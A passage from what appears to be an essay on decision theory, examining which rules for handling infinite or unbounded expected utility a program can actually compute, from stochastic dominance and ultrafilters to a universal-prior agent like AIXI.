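Ignoring small probabilities is the easiest rule to compute. If the cutoff is one in a thousand, at most a thousand outcomes can meet it, so the program has a short list to add up. Stochastic dominance is also easy to check for finitely many outcomes, since the program can sort them and compare running totals of probability. With infinitely many, the program can show that one option fails to dominate another by finding a utility level that the first is less likely to reach, but it needs a proof to show that no such level exists.

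The averaging rules all involve limits. A program can calculate the difference between the Petrograd and St. Petersburg games because a simple formula gives every term. If it has only a procedure that produces the terms one at a time, it can't determine from any finite number of them whether the sum converges, or to what value. For that, it also needs a bound on how much the remaining terms can add.

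No program can construct a free ultrafilter, because proving that one exists requires a form of the axiom of choice. A program could still handle expressions such as 2ω + 5 by comparing how fast the corresponding sequences grow, which gives the comparisons that hold for every free ultrafilter.

Layered utilities are simple to store but can be impossible to compare. A program that calculates two top-layer values to more and more decimal places will eventually find any difference between them, but if they are exactly equal, it may run forever and never reach the lower layer. Storing the values as fractions avoids this, because a program can check whether two fractions are equal.

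An agent with a universal prior has a harder problem. De Blanc's construction includes some environments that yield their enormous utilities only if the agent's first action is to go left, and others only if it goes right. Comparing the two actions environment by environment then produces infinite gains and infinite losses, so relative expectation gives no answer. Trimming the tails might produce a limit, but the program couldn't tell how close it was to that limit, because the payoffs grow faster than any computable function. Ignoring environments below a probability threshold leaves finitely many environments and finite values. But a program that approximates AIXI's weights from below may never be able to confirm that an environment is below the threshold, although it can confirm that one is above it.
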